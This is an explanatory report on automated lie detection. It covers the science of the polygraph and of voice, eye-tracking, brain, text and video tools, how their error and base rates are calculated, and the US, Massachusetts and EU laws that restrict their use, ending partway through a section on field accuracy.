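# Automated lie detection in court and under regulation: validation standards, error rates and bans

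## What the tools measure and how their errors are counted

Automated lie detection uses an instrument or a computer program to judge whether a person is telling the truth. Around the First World War, William Marston, a researcher at Harvard, tried to detect deception from blood pressure. A few years later John Larson, a California police officer with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that continuously recorded blood pressure, pulse and breathing. One of Larson's protégés added a sensor for sweating, which made it more or less the modern polygraph. By 2020 examiners were running more than 2.5 million polygraph screenings a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). Since about 2000, universities and companies have also built software that scores faces on video, voices, pupils, mouse movements or written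 statements.

A credibility assessment system is a tool that outputs a judgment or score on whether a person is telling the truth. The Pentagon added the term "credibility assessment" to its polygraph rules in January 2007 to cover other techniques as well, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program*. The current Pentagon directive, the Department of Defense's *Credibility Assessment (CA) Program* (2015), describes the field as using bodily reactions and behaviour "to test the agreement between an individual's memories and his or her statements". Under that definition, even a perfect tool would show a court only whether a witness is sincere. A witness who honestly misremembers a face would pass, because the statement and the memory agree.

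Whether a tool falls into the EU's legal category for polygraphs and similar tools depends more on its output than on its sensor. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of police software that transcribes an interview and marks where the speaker's tone changed. This software falls outside the category because it draws no conclusion about truthfulness. It would fall inside if it added a line reading "probably deceptive".

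### What each family of tools records

The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat, while a person answers yes/no questions. The standard scientific review of it is still *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee noted that polygraph practitioners claim the recorded reactions are stronger when people lie, not that the instrument measures deception directly.

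Voice stress analysis needs only a microphone and software that searches the voice for patterns its makers attribute to stress. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list it first among the tools that resemble polygraphs. Nemesysco, an Israeli vendor of voice-analysis software, told MIT Technology Review that American police use its product on suspects and that debt collectors use it on debtors.

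Eye-tracking tests use an infrared camera to track gaze, blinking and pupil width while a person answers a questionnaire on a screen. Psychologists at the University of Utah developed the best-known version, which the company Converus sells as EyeDetect. Leonetti's *Abracadabra, Hocus Pocus, Same Song, Different Chorus* recounts that in the psychologists' mock-crime studies, the liars answered the incriminating questions faster and their pupils widened more. The developers interpret the wider pupils as a sign of mental effort, on the theory that lying is harder than telling the truth.

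Brain tests come in two main forms. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes, and the analyst looks for event-related potentials, which are brief responses to a particular sight or sound. One company markets this method as "brain fingerprinting". Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes in response to brain activity after a delay. The hope is that withholding a true answer takes extra brain activity that a scanner can detect.

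Text software analyzes a person's words and takes no measurements of the body. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers collect statements and label each one true or false. A program converts each statement into numbers, which may be counts of certain kinds of word or an "embedding", a numerical summary of meaning. A model then learns which numbers go with which label and applies this to new statements. With a large language model, a user can skip the training and ask for a verdict.

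Video software applies a similar method to movement. Silent Talker, from Manchester Metropolitan University, tracks about 40 "channels", such as blink speed and head angle, and looks for combinations that match those of the liars in its training videos. These combinations are too complex to put into words. Other products don't use a camera. Neuro-ID, a Montana company, scores loan applicants on their mouse movements and keystrokes. Its founders found that deception was associated with slower responses, while EyeDetect's developers found faster ones. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, but a signal that changes direction between tasks is unlikely to be a good general sign of lying.

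### From a bodily sign to a lie

All of these tools depend on a mental process that nobody observes. According to Leonetti, lying is supposed to produce this process, which is supposed to produce the reaction that the sensor records. Researchers establish the link between lying and the reaction by telling some volunteers to lie and measuring how their reactions differ on average from those of truthful volunteers. The tool's user then reasons in the opposite direction, inferring from a stranger's reaction that the stranger is probably lying.

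A reaction is good evidence of lying only if it is rare among people who are telling the truth, and arousal is not. The National Research Council pointed out that fear of being disbelieved and anxiety about the test affect the same bodily measures. It also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may react much as liars are expected to. A 2012 review, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, states that no specific and unique response accompanies deception.

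MIT Technology Review describes the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, a New Jersey dock worker who offered to take a polygraph test to clear himself of a robbery. His mother died in the days before the test. He failed it, and a jury convicted him. An appeals court later threw out the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him in 40 minutes. It is impossible to know whether grief caused him to fail, because nothing in a polygraph chart distinguishes grief from guilt.

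Tools that look for mental effort or word choice avoid this problem but have another, because both can change for reasons other than lying. A question can be hard to answer truthfully because the person is tired, is working in a second language, or has complicated finances. Word choice varies with the subject and the speaker's schooling. AVATAR is an airport kiosk that scores travellers' faces and voices. Judee Burgoon, a researcher at the company that markets it, told MIT Technology Review that such systems "cannot directly measure deceit".

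Defenders of the technology can accept all of this and still argue that many useful tests are indirect. *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, a review from the practitioners' side, describes the polygraph as a probabilistic test, the kind used when direct observation and physical measurement are both impossible. James O'Shea, who develops Silent Talker, goes further and says that his team has no working model of why the system works and doesn't need one. The National Research Council partly agreed, conceding that a set of measurements might prove accurate enough to be useful in certain settings even though the theory behind it is weak.

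A theory of how a test works helps predict how well it will work in a new setting. The committee compared lie detection with airport X-ray machines. Engineers know how different materials absorb X-rays, so they can predict how a machine will perform on an object that no one has yet tried to smuggle. Nobody has comparable knowledge about lying. Accuracy measured on student volunteers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on asylum seekers, and a buyer who wants to use the tool on asylum seekers needs a study that tested it on them.

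### The comparison question test, step by step

The usual polygraph procedure in American policing is the comparison question test. It compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions, so that people don't fail merely for being nervous. The National Research Council describes several variants, which share most of their steps.

It begins with an interview of half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner takes a medical history, discusses the case, and goes over the test questions so that none comes as a surprise. In a burglary case the relevant question might be whether the examinee broke into the shop on Thursday night. A comparison question might be "Have you ever stolen anything?" Most people have, at some point. The examiner runs the interview so that even an innocent person will feel pushed to say no, and will then worry about having said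 it. (This is the "probable-lie" version. In the "directed-lie" version the examiner openly tells the examinee to give a false answer to a question such as whether he or she ever told a single lie before the age of 20.)

Many examiners then stage a demonstration to convince the examinee that the machine works. The examinee picks a playing card and denies having picked each card in turn, and the examiner announces which denial was false. The National Research Council noted that some of these demonstrations are deceptive.

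The examinee then answers ten to twelve yes/no questions over about five minutes while the attached sensors record, according to *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*. The first question is typically neutral, such as "Is today Friday?", because examiners regard the reaction to an opening question as meaningless. The examiner usually repeats the series.

To score the charts, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question, one bodily measure at a time, and gives a mark between +3 and −3 for which reaction was stronger and by how much. The examiner then adds up the marks. Cutoffs on the total classify the result as deceptive, truthful or inconclusive, and some agencies use a computer for this part. If the total indicates deception, the examiner normally resumes questioning with a remark like "you seem to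 be having a problem" with this subject.

The test assumes that innocent people worry more about the comparison questions and guilty people more about the relevant ones. But an innocent suspect also knows which question could lead to prison. The result also depends heavily on how the examiner handles the interview, and the National Research Council thought it misleading to call the examination a purely physiological measurement.

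A rival procedure, the concealed information test, measures whether a person recognizes details of a crime, without asking about guilt. The examiner presents several possible details, such as five ways a burglar could have entered the house, and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The test works only where investigators have kept such details out of the news, so it is no use for general screening.

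### Who has to decide, and about what

A judge decides whether a jury may hear a result about one person and one event, usually alongside other evidence. An employer, or a legislature that regulates employers, decides whether the tool may be used on applicants and staff, most of whom have nothing serious to hide. Border and security-vetting agencies test many people to find a very few, though they can follow up a bad result with more questions. A certifying body decides whether a product may be used at all, but its certificate means little unless it specifies the people, purpose and cutoff score it covers.

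Vetting agencies sometimes also use lie detectors to get people to confess. The National Research Council describes an experiment on students who had received improper advance information about a test. Thirteen of the 20 students whom researchers connected to a fake lie detector admitted this, compared with one of the 20 whom they simply asked. An agency may reasonably value this effect, but any device that people believe in would produce it, so confessions are not evidence that a device can tell who is lying.

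### Sensitivity, false positives and the base rate

Counting errors requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who in a study lied. The US Department of Energy's polygraph programme shows how errors can be miscounted without it. Among its first 2,000 examinations of staff, which were meant to find spies and saboteurs, 85 people reacted strongly enough to need further testing. All 85 then admitted to some minor security lapse, which programme officials took as a sign of high accuracy. But the National Research Council was repeatedly told that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor lapse, and nobody had questioned a comparison group of people who had passed. All 85 were therefore false alarms if the test was meant to detect spies (barring some bigger secret), and if it was meant to detect any lapse at all, it had probably missed a great many people.

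Given ground truth, three quantities do most of the work:

- Sensitivity is the share of liars whom the tool flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom the tool flags as lying.
- The base rate is the share of the people tested who are in fact lying.

The first two describe how the tool performs at a particular cutoff on a particular kind of person. Vendors cannot supply the base rate, because it depends on the group being tested.

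A tool that is right 75% of the time about both liars and truthful people has a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. This accuracy is realistic, since Loconte and colleagues put the average for text software at 74.4% when half the statements are lies. If the tool screens 10,000 travellers, of whom 100 are lying, it flags 75 of the liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 truthful travellers. About 3% of the 2,550 people flagged are lying.

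Use the same tool on 10,000 people of whom half are lying, and the picture changes completely.

| Result for 10,000 people | 100 are lying | 5,000 are lying |
|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 75 | 3,750 |
| Truthful people flagged | 2,475 | 1,250 |
| Liars passed | 25 | 1,250 |
| Truthful people passed | 7,425 | 3,750 |
| Share of those flagged who lied | 2.9% | 75% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value, which is what the officer or juror wants to know. It equals the tool's advertised 75% in the right-hand column only because half the people in that column are lying. Someone who hears "75% accurate" and concludes that a flagged traveller is 75% likely to be lying has unknowingly assumed that half of all travellers lie.

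A court can summarise the strength of the result as a likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3, so a liar is three times as likely as a truthful person to fail the test. When someone fails, the odds that they were lying are three times what they were before the test. For the travellers, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 3 to 99, which is the 2.9% in the table. A juror who starts at even odds ends at 3 to 1, and one who starts with a 10% suspicion (1 to 9) ends at 25% (3 to 9). Passing the test divides the odds by 3, so it moves the first juror from 50% to 25%.

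A factor of 3 carries some weight, and a court might admit other evidence that is no stronger. But multiplying the odds by 3 is valid only if the test result is new information. If the examiner had read the case file and scored the charts with it in mind, the jury would be counting the file twice. Repeating the test justifies a second factor of 3 only if the errors are independent, and they may not be, since someone who was terrified during the first test may well be terrified during the second.

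### Moving the threshold

Most of these tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as a lie. A lower cutoff catches more liars but also accuses more truthful people. The National Research Council called the choice of cutoff a policy decision and found that the agencies using polygraphs showed little awareness of this. It also described a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, in which six interpreters judged the same 30 charts, half of them from innocent people. At the same nominal cutoff, the most cautious interpreter would have accused 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%.

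Researchers can compare tools without choosing a cutoff by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff, which produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect tool. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful person. The National Research Council gives the example of a test with an area of 0.80. This test flags 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people at a lenient cutoff, 72.5% and 27.5% at a balanced one, and 88% and 50% at a suspicious one. On the same simple model, the 75% tool above has an area of about 0.83. The area is useful for ranking tools, but it doesn't show how many people a tool will flag at a given cutoff.

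The committee's best-known calculation combines threshold and base rate. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. This was generous, since the median in its laboratory data was 0.86 and it expected field results to be worse. At a loose threshold, 8 of the 10 spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. At a strict threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The table adds an intermediate threshold and, for contrast, results for the same test on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

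| Threshold | Spies flagged (of 10) | Loyal staff flagged (of 9,990) | Spies as share of flagged | Guilty suspects flagged (of 5,000) | Innocent suspects flagged (of 5,000) | Guilty as share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 2,500 | 170 | 94% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 1,000 | 19 | 98% |

Changing the threshold does not make the screening programme reliable. The strict threshold makes a failed test much stronger evidence of spying (the likelihood ratio rises from about 5 to about 51), but about 19 in 20 of those who fail are still loyal. To catch 8 spies and have at least half of those who fail be spies, the test could wrongly flag no more than 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees. That is a false positive rate of 0.08%, compared with 16% at the loose threshold, and incremental improvement would not close that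 gap. When the National Research Council varied accuracy, threshold and base rate in turn, the base rate mattered most by far.

The National Research Council observed that medicine also screens healthy people with imperfect tests, but does so where the test is far more accurate than the polygraph appears to be, or where a better test exists for people who test positive. Lie detection has no better second test. The committee advised that agencies insisting on polygraph screening should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against the employee. It allowed that screening might still deter some spies from applying, though this would depend on what applicants believe about the machine.

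### What "percent correct" hides

Vendors and many studies reduce their results to one figure, the percentage of correct calls. In the spy example, that percentage rises as the test becomes less useful for catching spies, from 84% at the loose threshold to 97% at the middle one and 99.5% at the strict one, which misses 8 of the 10 spies. Passing all 10,000 employees without testing anyone would score 99.9%. Text software has the same problem. When nine statements in ten belong to one class, Loconte and colleagues estimate average accuracy at 83.6%. That sounds better than 74.4%, but always giving the more common answer would score 90%.

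Excluding inconclusive results can also inflate reported accuracy. An examiner who calls difficult cases inconclusive and leaves them out of the count will look more accurate than one who attempts them all. The National Research Council found that the share of inconclusive results ranged from zero to 50% in nine data sets from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute.

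## Uses the law forbids whatever the accuracy

Some laws ban lie detection in particular settings however accurate it is, so a buyer should check these bans first. The main ones are the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, a wider Massachusetts statute and one provision of the EU's AI Act. All three protect employees and job applicants, but none stops the police from testing a suspect.

### The American federal ban

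The Employee Polygraph Protection Act prohibits most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff. Under the detailed rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an employer may not require, request or even suggest a test, or penalise anyone for refusing or failing one. It also may not use or ask about the results of a test that someone else ran, so it can't avoid the ban by buying scores from an outside vendor. An examiner hired solely to run tests ordinarily does not count as an employer. If courts treated software vendors the same way, the legal risk would fall mainly on their customers.

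The regulations also forbid bluffing. An employer may not connect an employee to a polygraph whose results nobody intends to read, leave the machine in the room during questioning, or hint that it might be used. A private American employer therefore cannot lawfully exploit people's readiness to confess when they believe a machine can detect their lies.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act exempts federal, state and local governments as employers. The federal government may also test some private individuals who do national-security work, according to Boston University's staff summary, *Polygraph Protection Act*. These exemptions make it legal to vet intelligence officers by polygraph.

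Private employers have three narrower exemptions:

- Firms that supply guards, alarms or armoured cars may test applicants for certain jobs.
- Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to the drugs, and current staff during an investigation.
- Any employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may test an employee who had access to the property and whom it reasonably suspects. It cannot then dismiss the employee on the strength of the chart alone, because the Act requires additional supporting evidence.

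An employer can report a theft to the police and let them give staff lie detector tests on its premises during working hours. But it may not pay for those tests, and federal regulations bar it from receiving the results.

### Does the definition reach software?

The definition of a lie detector in the United States Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection* (2024) names the polygraph, the deceptograph, the voice stress analyzer and the psychological stress evaluator. It also covers "any other similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" used to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty.

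The ban clearly covers voice-stress software. The regulations define a voice stress analyzer to include any system that uses voice stress analysis, whether or not it gives an opinion on honesty, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by relabelling the output "stress" instead of "deception".

Text software has a much better chance of escaping the ban. The regulations exclude written or oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", which are typically questionnaires about matters such as an applicant's attitude to theft. A vendor could argue that its language model is a better machine for scoring the same kind of test. An opponent could reply that the exclusion covers tests "commonly referred to as" honesty tests, and that when the Labor Department issued the rule in 1991, nobody used that phrase for a program that judges whether ordinary interview answers are lies. The vendor's reading seems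 closer to the words of the rule, but a court could go either way.

Eye-tracking and video tools are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as a "similar device". An eye-tracking test closely resembles a polygraph for this purpose, because a sensor records reactions and the output is an opinion about honesty. A video interview that produces a score for "cultural fit" is less similar, because the employer can deny that the score is an opinion about honesty. The vendor's marketing material may well be the deciding evidence in such a case.

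The exemptions apply only to polygraphs, which the regulations define as instruments that continuously record cardiovascular activity, breathing and the skin's electrical response. If a court decided that a newer tool, such as an eye-tracking test, was a lie detector, a guard company could not use it on applicants, even with evidence that it was more accurate than the polygraph the company is allowed to give them.

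### Massachusetts and the CVS case

The federal Act leaves stricter state laws in place, including the Massachusetts statute. That statute's definition of a lie detector test covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination", so a questionnaire that escapes the federal ban can fall under the state one. The definition includes a test used for the purpose of "purporting to assist in" detecting deception or verifying truthfulness, even if it produces no diagnosis of honesty. An employer cannot avoid the law by running the test in another state, and every job application must carry a printed notice that lie detector tests are unlawful.

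Brendan Baker used this statute to challenge a video interview he took for a supply-chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS. He had applied around January 2021, and CVS had him interview on software from HireVue. According to the court's order, in FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, Baker alleged that HireVue sent recordings of applicants answering questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" to a platform called Affectiva, which analyzed their facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice. CVS then allegedly received an "employability score" for each applicant. Baker also alleged that HireVue had promoted its product as helping with "lie detection" and with screening out "embellishers".

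The court never decided whether this was a lie detector test. CVS did not contest that claim at the early stage the case reached, and asked the court to dismiss only the separate claim that its application form lacked the required notice. Judge Saris refused in February 2024, on two grounds:

- CVS argued that applicants had no right to sue over a missing notice. The judge held that the statute plainly lets any person "aggrieved" by a breach of the relevant subsection sue, and that subsection includes the notice rule.
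- CVS also argued that a missing notice had done Baker no concrete harm, which a federal lawsuit requires. US appeals courts disagree about how much harm a person must show after being denied information. The judge found that Baker had alleged enough even on a strict view, because the notice would have "primed" him to look at the interview more critically.

The judge added in a footnote that applicants who had never taken the HireVue interview might "be in a different boat" on the question of harm.

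The case settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), and JD Supra's *Compliance Check* reports that the terms were confidential. Within two months, Baker's law firm had filed two proposed class actions against other retailers in state court, where the federal rule on concrete harm does not apply. By May 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) described a growing number of such suits. But a missing notice is much easier to prove than the claim that a video interview detects lies, and these suits can succeed without any court ruling on the software. The allegations in *Baker* fit the statute well, especially the alleged sales claims about lie detection, but no precedent confirms this reading.

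### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, and two of its tiers matter most for lie detection. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices outright, and a longer list of "high-risk" systems is legal if the systems meet set requirements. The Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education and generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The high-risk requirements for emotion recognition systems do not start until 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

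The prohibition, in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

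The AI Act's ban covers vendors who put an AI system on the market for this purpose and employers who use one. It covers only AI systems, so a polygraph whose charts an examiner scores by hand falls under national employment and data protection law instead. American federal law does nearly the opposite, since its exemptions apply only to the polygraph and not to any newer device.

The ban applies only to systems that infer a person's emotions from biometric data. It covers software that concludes an employee is unhappy because they aren't smiling, but not software that just counts a newsreader's smiles. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. The European Commission interprets biometric data to include voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity and typing rhythm. A program that only reads written text is outside the ban.

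Whether it is legal to analyze a job interview could therefore depend on the input. The ban covers a model that analyzes the applicant's voice but not one that analyzes written answers. It is less clear whether the ban covers analysis of a transcript of spoken answers. Guidance from the Danish digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, 2025) excludes the analysis of written content but lists a person's use of language, along with tone of voice, as an example of biometric data.

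**At work or in education.** The guidelines apply the ban to applicants, trainees, contractors, volunteers and remote workers. The ban does not protect customers, so it does not stop a bank from using cameras to look for people about to commit a robbery, provided the bank doesn't track its own staff. It also does not cover an insurer that analyzes claimants' voices. A university may track students' gaze during an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not use the same camera to detect anxiety. Denmark's guidance specifically rules out reading students' emotions to catch cheating.

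The European Commission interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly. It takes "safety" to mean protecting life and health, not protecting property against theft or fraud. An employer might monitor stress in someone operating dangerous machinery, but could not use the data to judge that person's work. Investigating a theft, which is the main reason an ordinary American employer is allowed to use a polygraph, would not qualify.

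### Is a lie an emotion?

A workplace lie detector easily satisfies most of these conditions, but lying is not obviously an emotion. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term and bans only systems "to infer emotions". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions. If so, an employer could argue that its software detects an intention to deceive rather than an emotion.

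The European Commission disagrees. It wants the ban to have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, so in its guidelines it reads "emotions" in Article 5(1)(f) as "emotions or intentions". The law firm Freshfields understands the guidelines the same way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority does too. The Commission also gives lie detectors as an example of emotion recognition, although the example concerns police work. The Danish agency says explicitly that the ban covers AI systems that analyze a candidate's face or voice in a job interview to assess honesty or stress.

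An employer could still challenge this in court with some good arguments. Lawmakers included "intentions" in the definition but not in the ban, which may have been deliberate. They also listed polygraphs and similar tools separately from emotion recognition among the high-risk systems, as though they were different. The Danish guidance states its conclusion about honesty without explaining how honesty is an emotion. A defendant would insist on the exact wording because the maximum fine for breaking an Article 5 ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives this figure for a newer ban in the same article.

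The strength of these arguments depends on how the tool is supposed to work. A voice-stress system infers an emotion, such as stress or fear, and treats it as a sign of lying, so the ban covers it even under the narrow reading. An eye-tracking test looks for mental effort, which is hard to call an emotion. A video model trained directly on labelled lies may not represent any emotion that its makers could identify. The ban applies to these last two tools only if a court accepts that "emotions" includes intentions. A court probably would, because otherwise an employer could not use a tool to detect that an applicant is nervous but could use one to conclude that the applicant is a liar, which is much more damaging.

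The three laws apply roughly as follows to a private employer that wants to test applicants or staff. Entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are interpretations of the text that no court has confirmed.

| Tool | US federal ban | Massachusetts ban | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph with hand-scored charts | Applies, with exemptions | Applies | Does not apply |
| Voice-stress software | Applies, no exemptions | Applies | Applies |
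| Eye-tracking test | Probably applies, no exemptions | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| Video interview with an honesty score | Unclear | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| Software that judges written answers | Probably does not apply | Probably applies | Does not apply |

### The scientific reason for the ban

EU lawmakers explained the ban in recital 44 of the Act, part of its non-binding preamble. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. They listed limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings.

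Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three problems in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial movements that the Commission's guidelines cite. The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl (limited reliability), and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration (lack of specificity). Researchers also had not studied the effects of culture and context well enough to know how far their findings generalise. Limited reliability lowers a tool's sensitivity, and lack of specificity raises its false positive rate.

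Later work has not settled the argument. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations across world regions, which suggests more regularity than Barrett's review might lead one to expect. But their data did not show what each person felt. A meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, published the same year, found that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with the facial expressions that theory predicts.

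A lie detector that infers deception from emotion would flag honest applicants who were nervous, even if it recognised fear perfectly. Similarly, the chair of the Dutch data protection authority says in Privacy-Web's *AP emoties herkennen met AI dubieus en risicovol* that a high heart rate is not always a sign of fear.

The scientific objection does not explain why the ban covers only work and education, since faces are no easier to read at a border. Lawmakers' second reason was that workers and students are in a weak position compared with the people assessing them. This is a fair reason to protect job applicants, but it applies at least as strongly to suspects and asylum seekers, who cannot simply walk away. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's own data protection bodies called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for specified health and research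 uses. A defender of the narrower law could answer that police and border uses will at least have to meet the high-risk requirements, though that answer is weaker until those requirements apply in December 2027.

### Enforcement and other limits

Regulators have only begun to enforce the Article 5 bans. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices in September 2026, covering telemarketing and other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The agency supervises the emotion recognition ban and four others, including those on manipulation and social scoring, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. No regulator appears to have published a fine under Article 5(1)(f) by early December 2026.

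Data protection law has a longer record than the AI Act in this area, and it also protects customers. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by using AI to recognise the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data that needs special protection. A company that sells voice analysis for use on customers therefore still faces legal risk, even though the AI Act's ban is limited to work and education.

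EU countries may also pass stricter rules to protect workers, and a newer EU law already sets stricter rules for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive, which countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bars these platforms from using automated systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, even if the data is not biometric. A delivery company that used text software to judge whether a courier's messages were truthful would fall outside Article 5(1)(f), but to avoid the directive's ban it would have to argue that an intention to deceive is not a psychological state.

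## Measured accuracy of the polygraph, voice-stress, eye-tracking and brain tests

Researchers have studied the polygraph far more than any other lie detector. It does better than chance in tests about one known incident. Its leading critics accept this but deny that anyone knows its error rate on real suspects.

### The polygraph on single incidents

The National Research Council committee found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy for its 2003 review but could use only 57. A usable study had to include both guilty and innocent people, establish the truth independently of the test, and hide that truth from whoever scored the charts. Most of the 57 were still of lower quality than the research American science agencies normally fund.

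Fifty-two laboratory data sets covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students and other volunteers in mock crimes. Their median area under the ROC curve was 0.86, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. Seven field data sets, covering 582 tests from police and examiners' files, had a median of 0.89.

Results varied widely around those medians. Among studies with a false positive rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. The National Research Council examined sample size, study quality, funding source and other factors, but none explained the variation. Newer studies reported no higher accuracy than older ones. A court therefore can't assume that a particular examiner performs near the median.

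The committee expected accuracy to be even lower in ordinary use. Medical tests usually do worse in general use than in early trials, which have clear-cut cases and expert staff, and polygraph studies have the same advantages. The committee was less sure how higher stakes would affect accuracy. A guilty suspect facing prison may react more strongly than a student in a mock theft, but an innocent suspect who fears a false accusation may also react more strongly.

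There is also very little evidence on whether error rates differ between groups. In 1,141 examinations from US Defense Department training classes, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. No research report on those data was available, and a later study of 375 tests found no reliable difference.

The polygraph profession's own figures are higher. In *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, Gougler, Nelson and colleagues combined 38 studies for the American Polygraph Association in 2011 and reported an average accuracy of 86.9%, excluding the 12.8% of results that were inconclusive. Counting those, about 76% of examinations gave the right answer.

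Their survey also covered two techniques with reported accuracy above 99%, and they urged caution about both. The developers had taken part in the supporting studies. In a small study of one technique, the researchers removed a truthful participant who had made a false confession. For replication studies of the other, the survey team at first received data only on the cases that the scorers had got right.

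*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) analyzed 138 data sets with 11,053 decisions, deliberately including studies that earlier reviewers had considered substandard. Its main measure was the correlation between guilt or innocence and the test result, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The average was 0.69, with inconclusive results counted as halfway between passing and failing. In 11 studies near the median, examiners were right 86% of the time when they reached a decision.

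Honts and colleagues also calculated a pooled sensitivity of 88% and a specificity (the share of truthful people who pass) of 84%. They called both figures "suspect" because the studies used different scoring methods and cutoffs. Honts and Handler both work as polygraph examiners and expert witnesses. The paper lists Handler's affiliation as Converus, the company that sells EyeDetect, but its conflict-of-interest statement doesn't mention the company.

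The National Research Council's 0.86 is an area under a curve, not a percentage of correct answers, so the three reviews did not all find the polygraph to be about 86% accurate. On the simple model used earlier, 0.86 corresponds to about 78% correct at a balanced cutoff with no inconclusive results.

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar argued that polygraph supporters had misrepresented the 2003 review as support for 90% accuracy. They also reviewed the later research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the error rate remained unknown.

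There is a stronger case that the concealed information test, which checks whether a person recognizes details of the crime, protects innocent people. A researcher interviewed in CREST Research's *The Polygraph* gives the example of a question with six possible answers. An innocent person has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer, and a 1 in 36 chance of doing so on two such questions. This assumes that all six answers seem equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the details of the crime.

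The National Research Council found a median area under the ROC curve of 0.88 for 13 concealed information tests and 0.85 for 37 comparison question tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. Honts and colleagues object that the concealed information test missed many guilty people in the few field studies of it. Even in Japan, the only country where police use the test widely, they estimate that it is used in 0.6% of criminal cases.

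### How confessions inflate field accuracy

Field researchers usually rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. The difficulty is that the polygraph result itself affects who confesses. Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, describes how this distorts the results:

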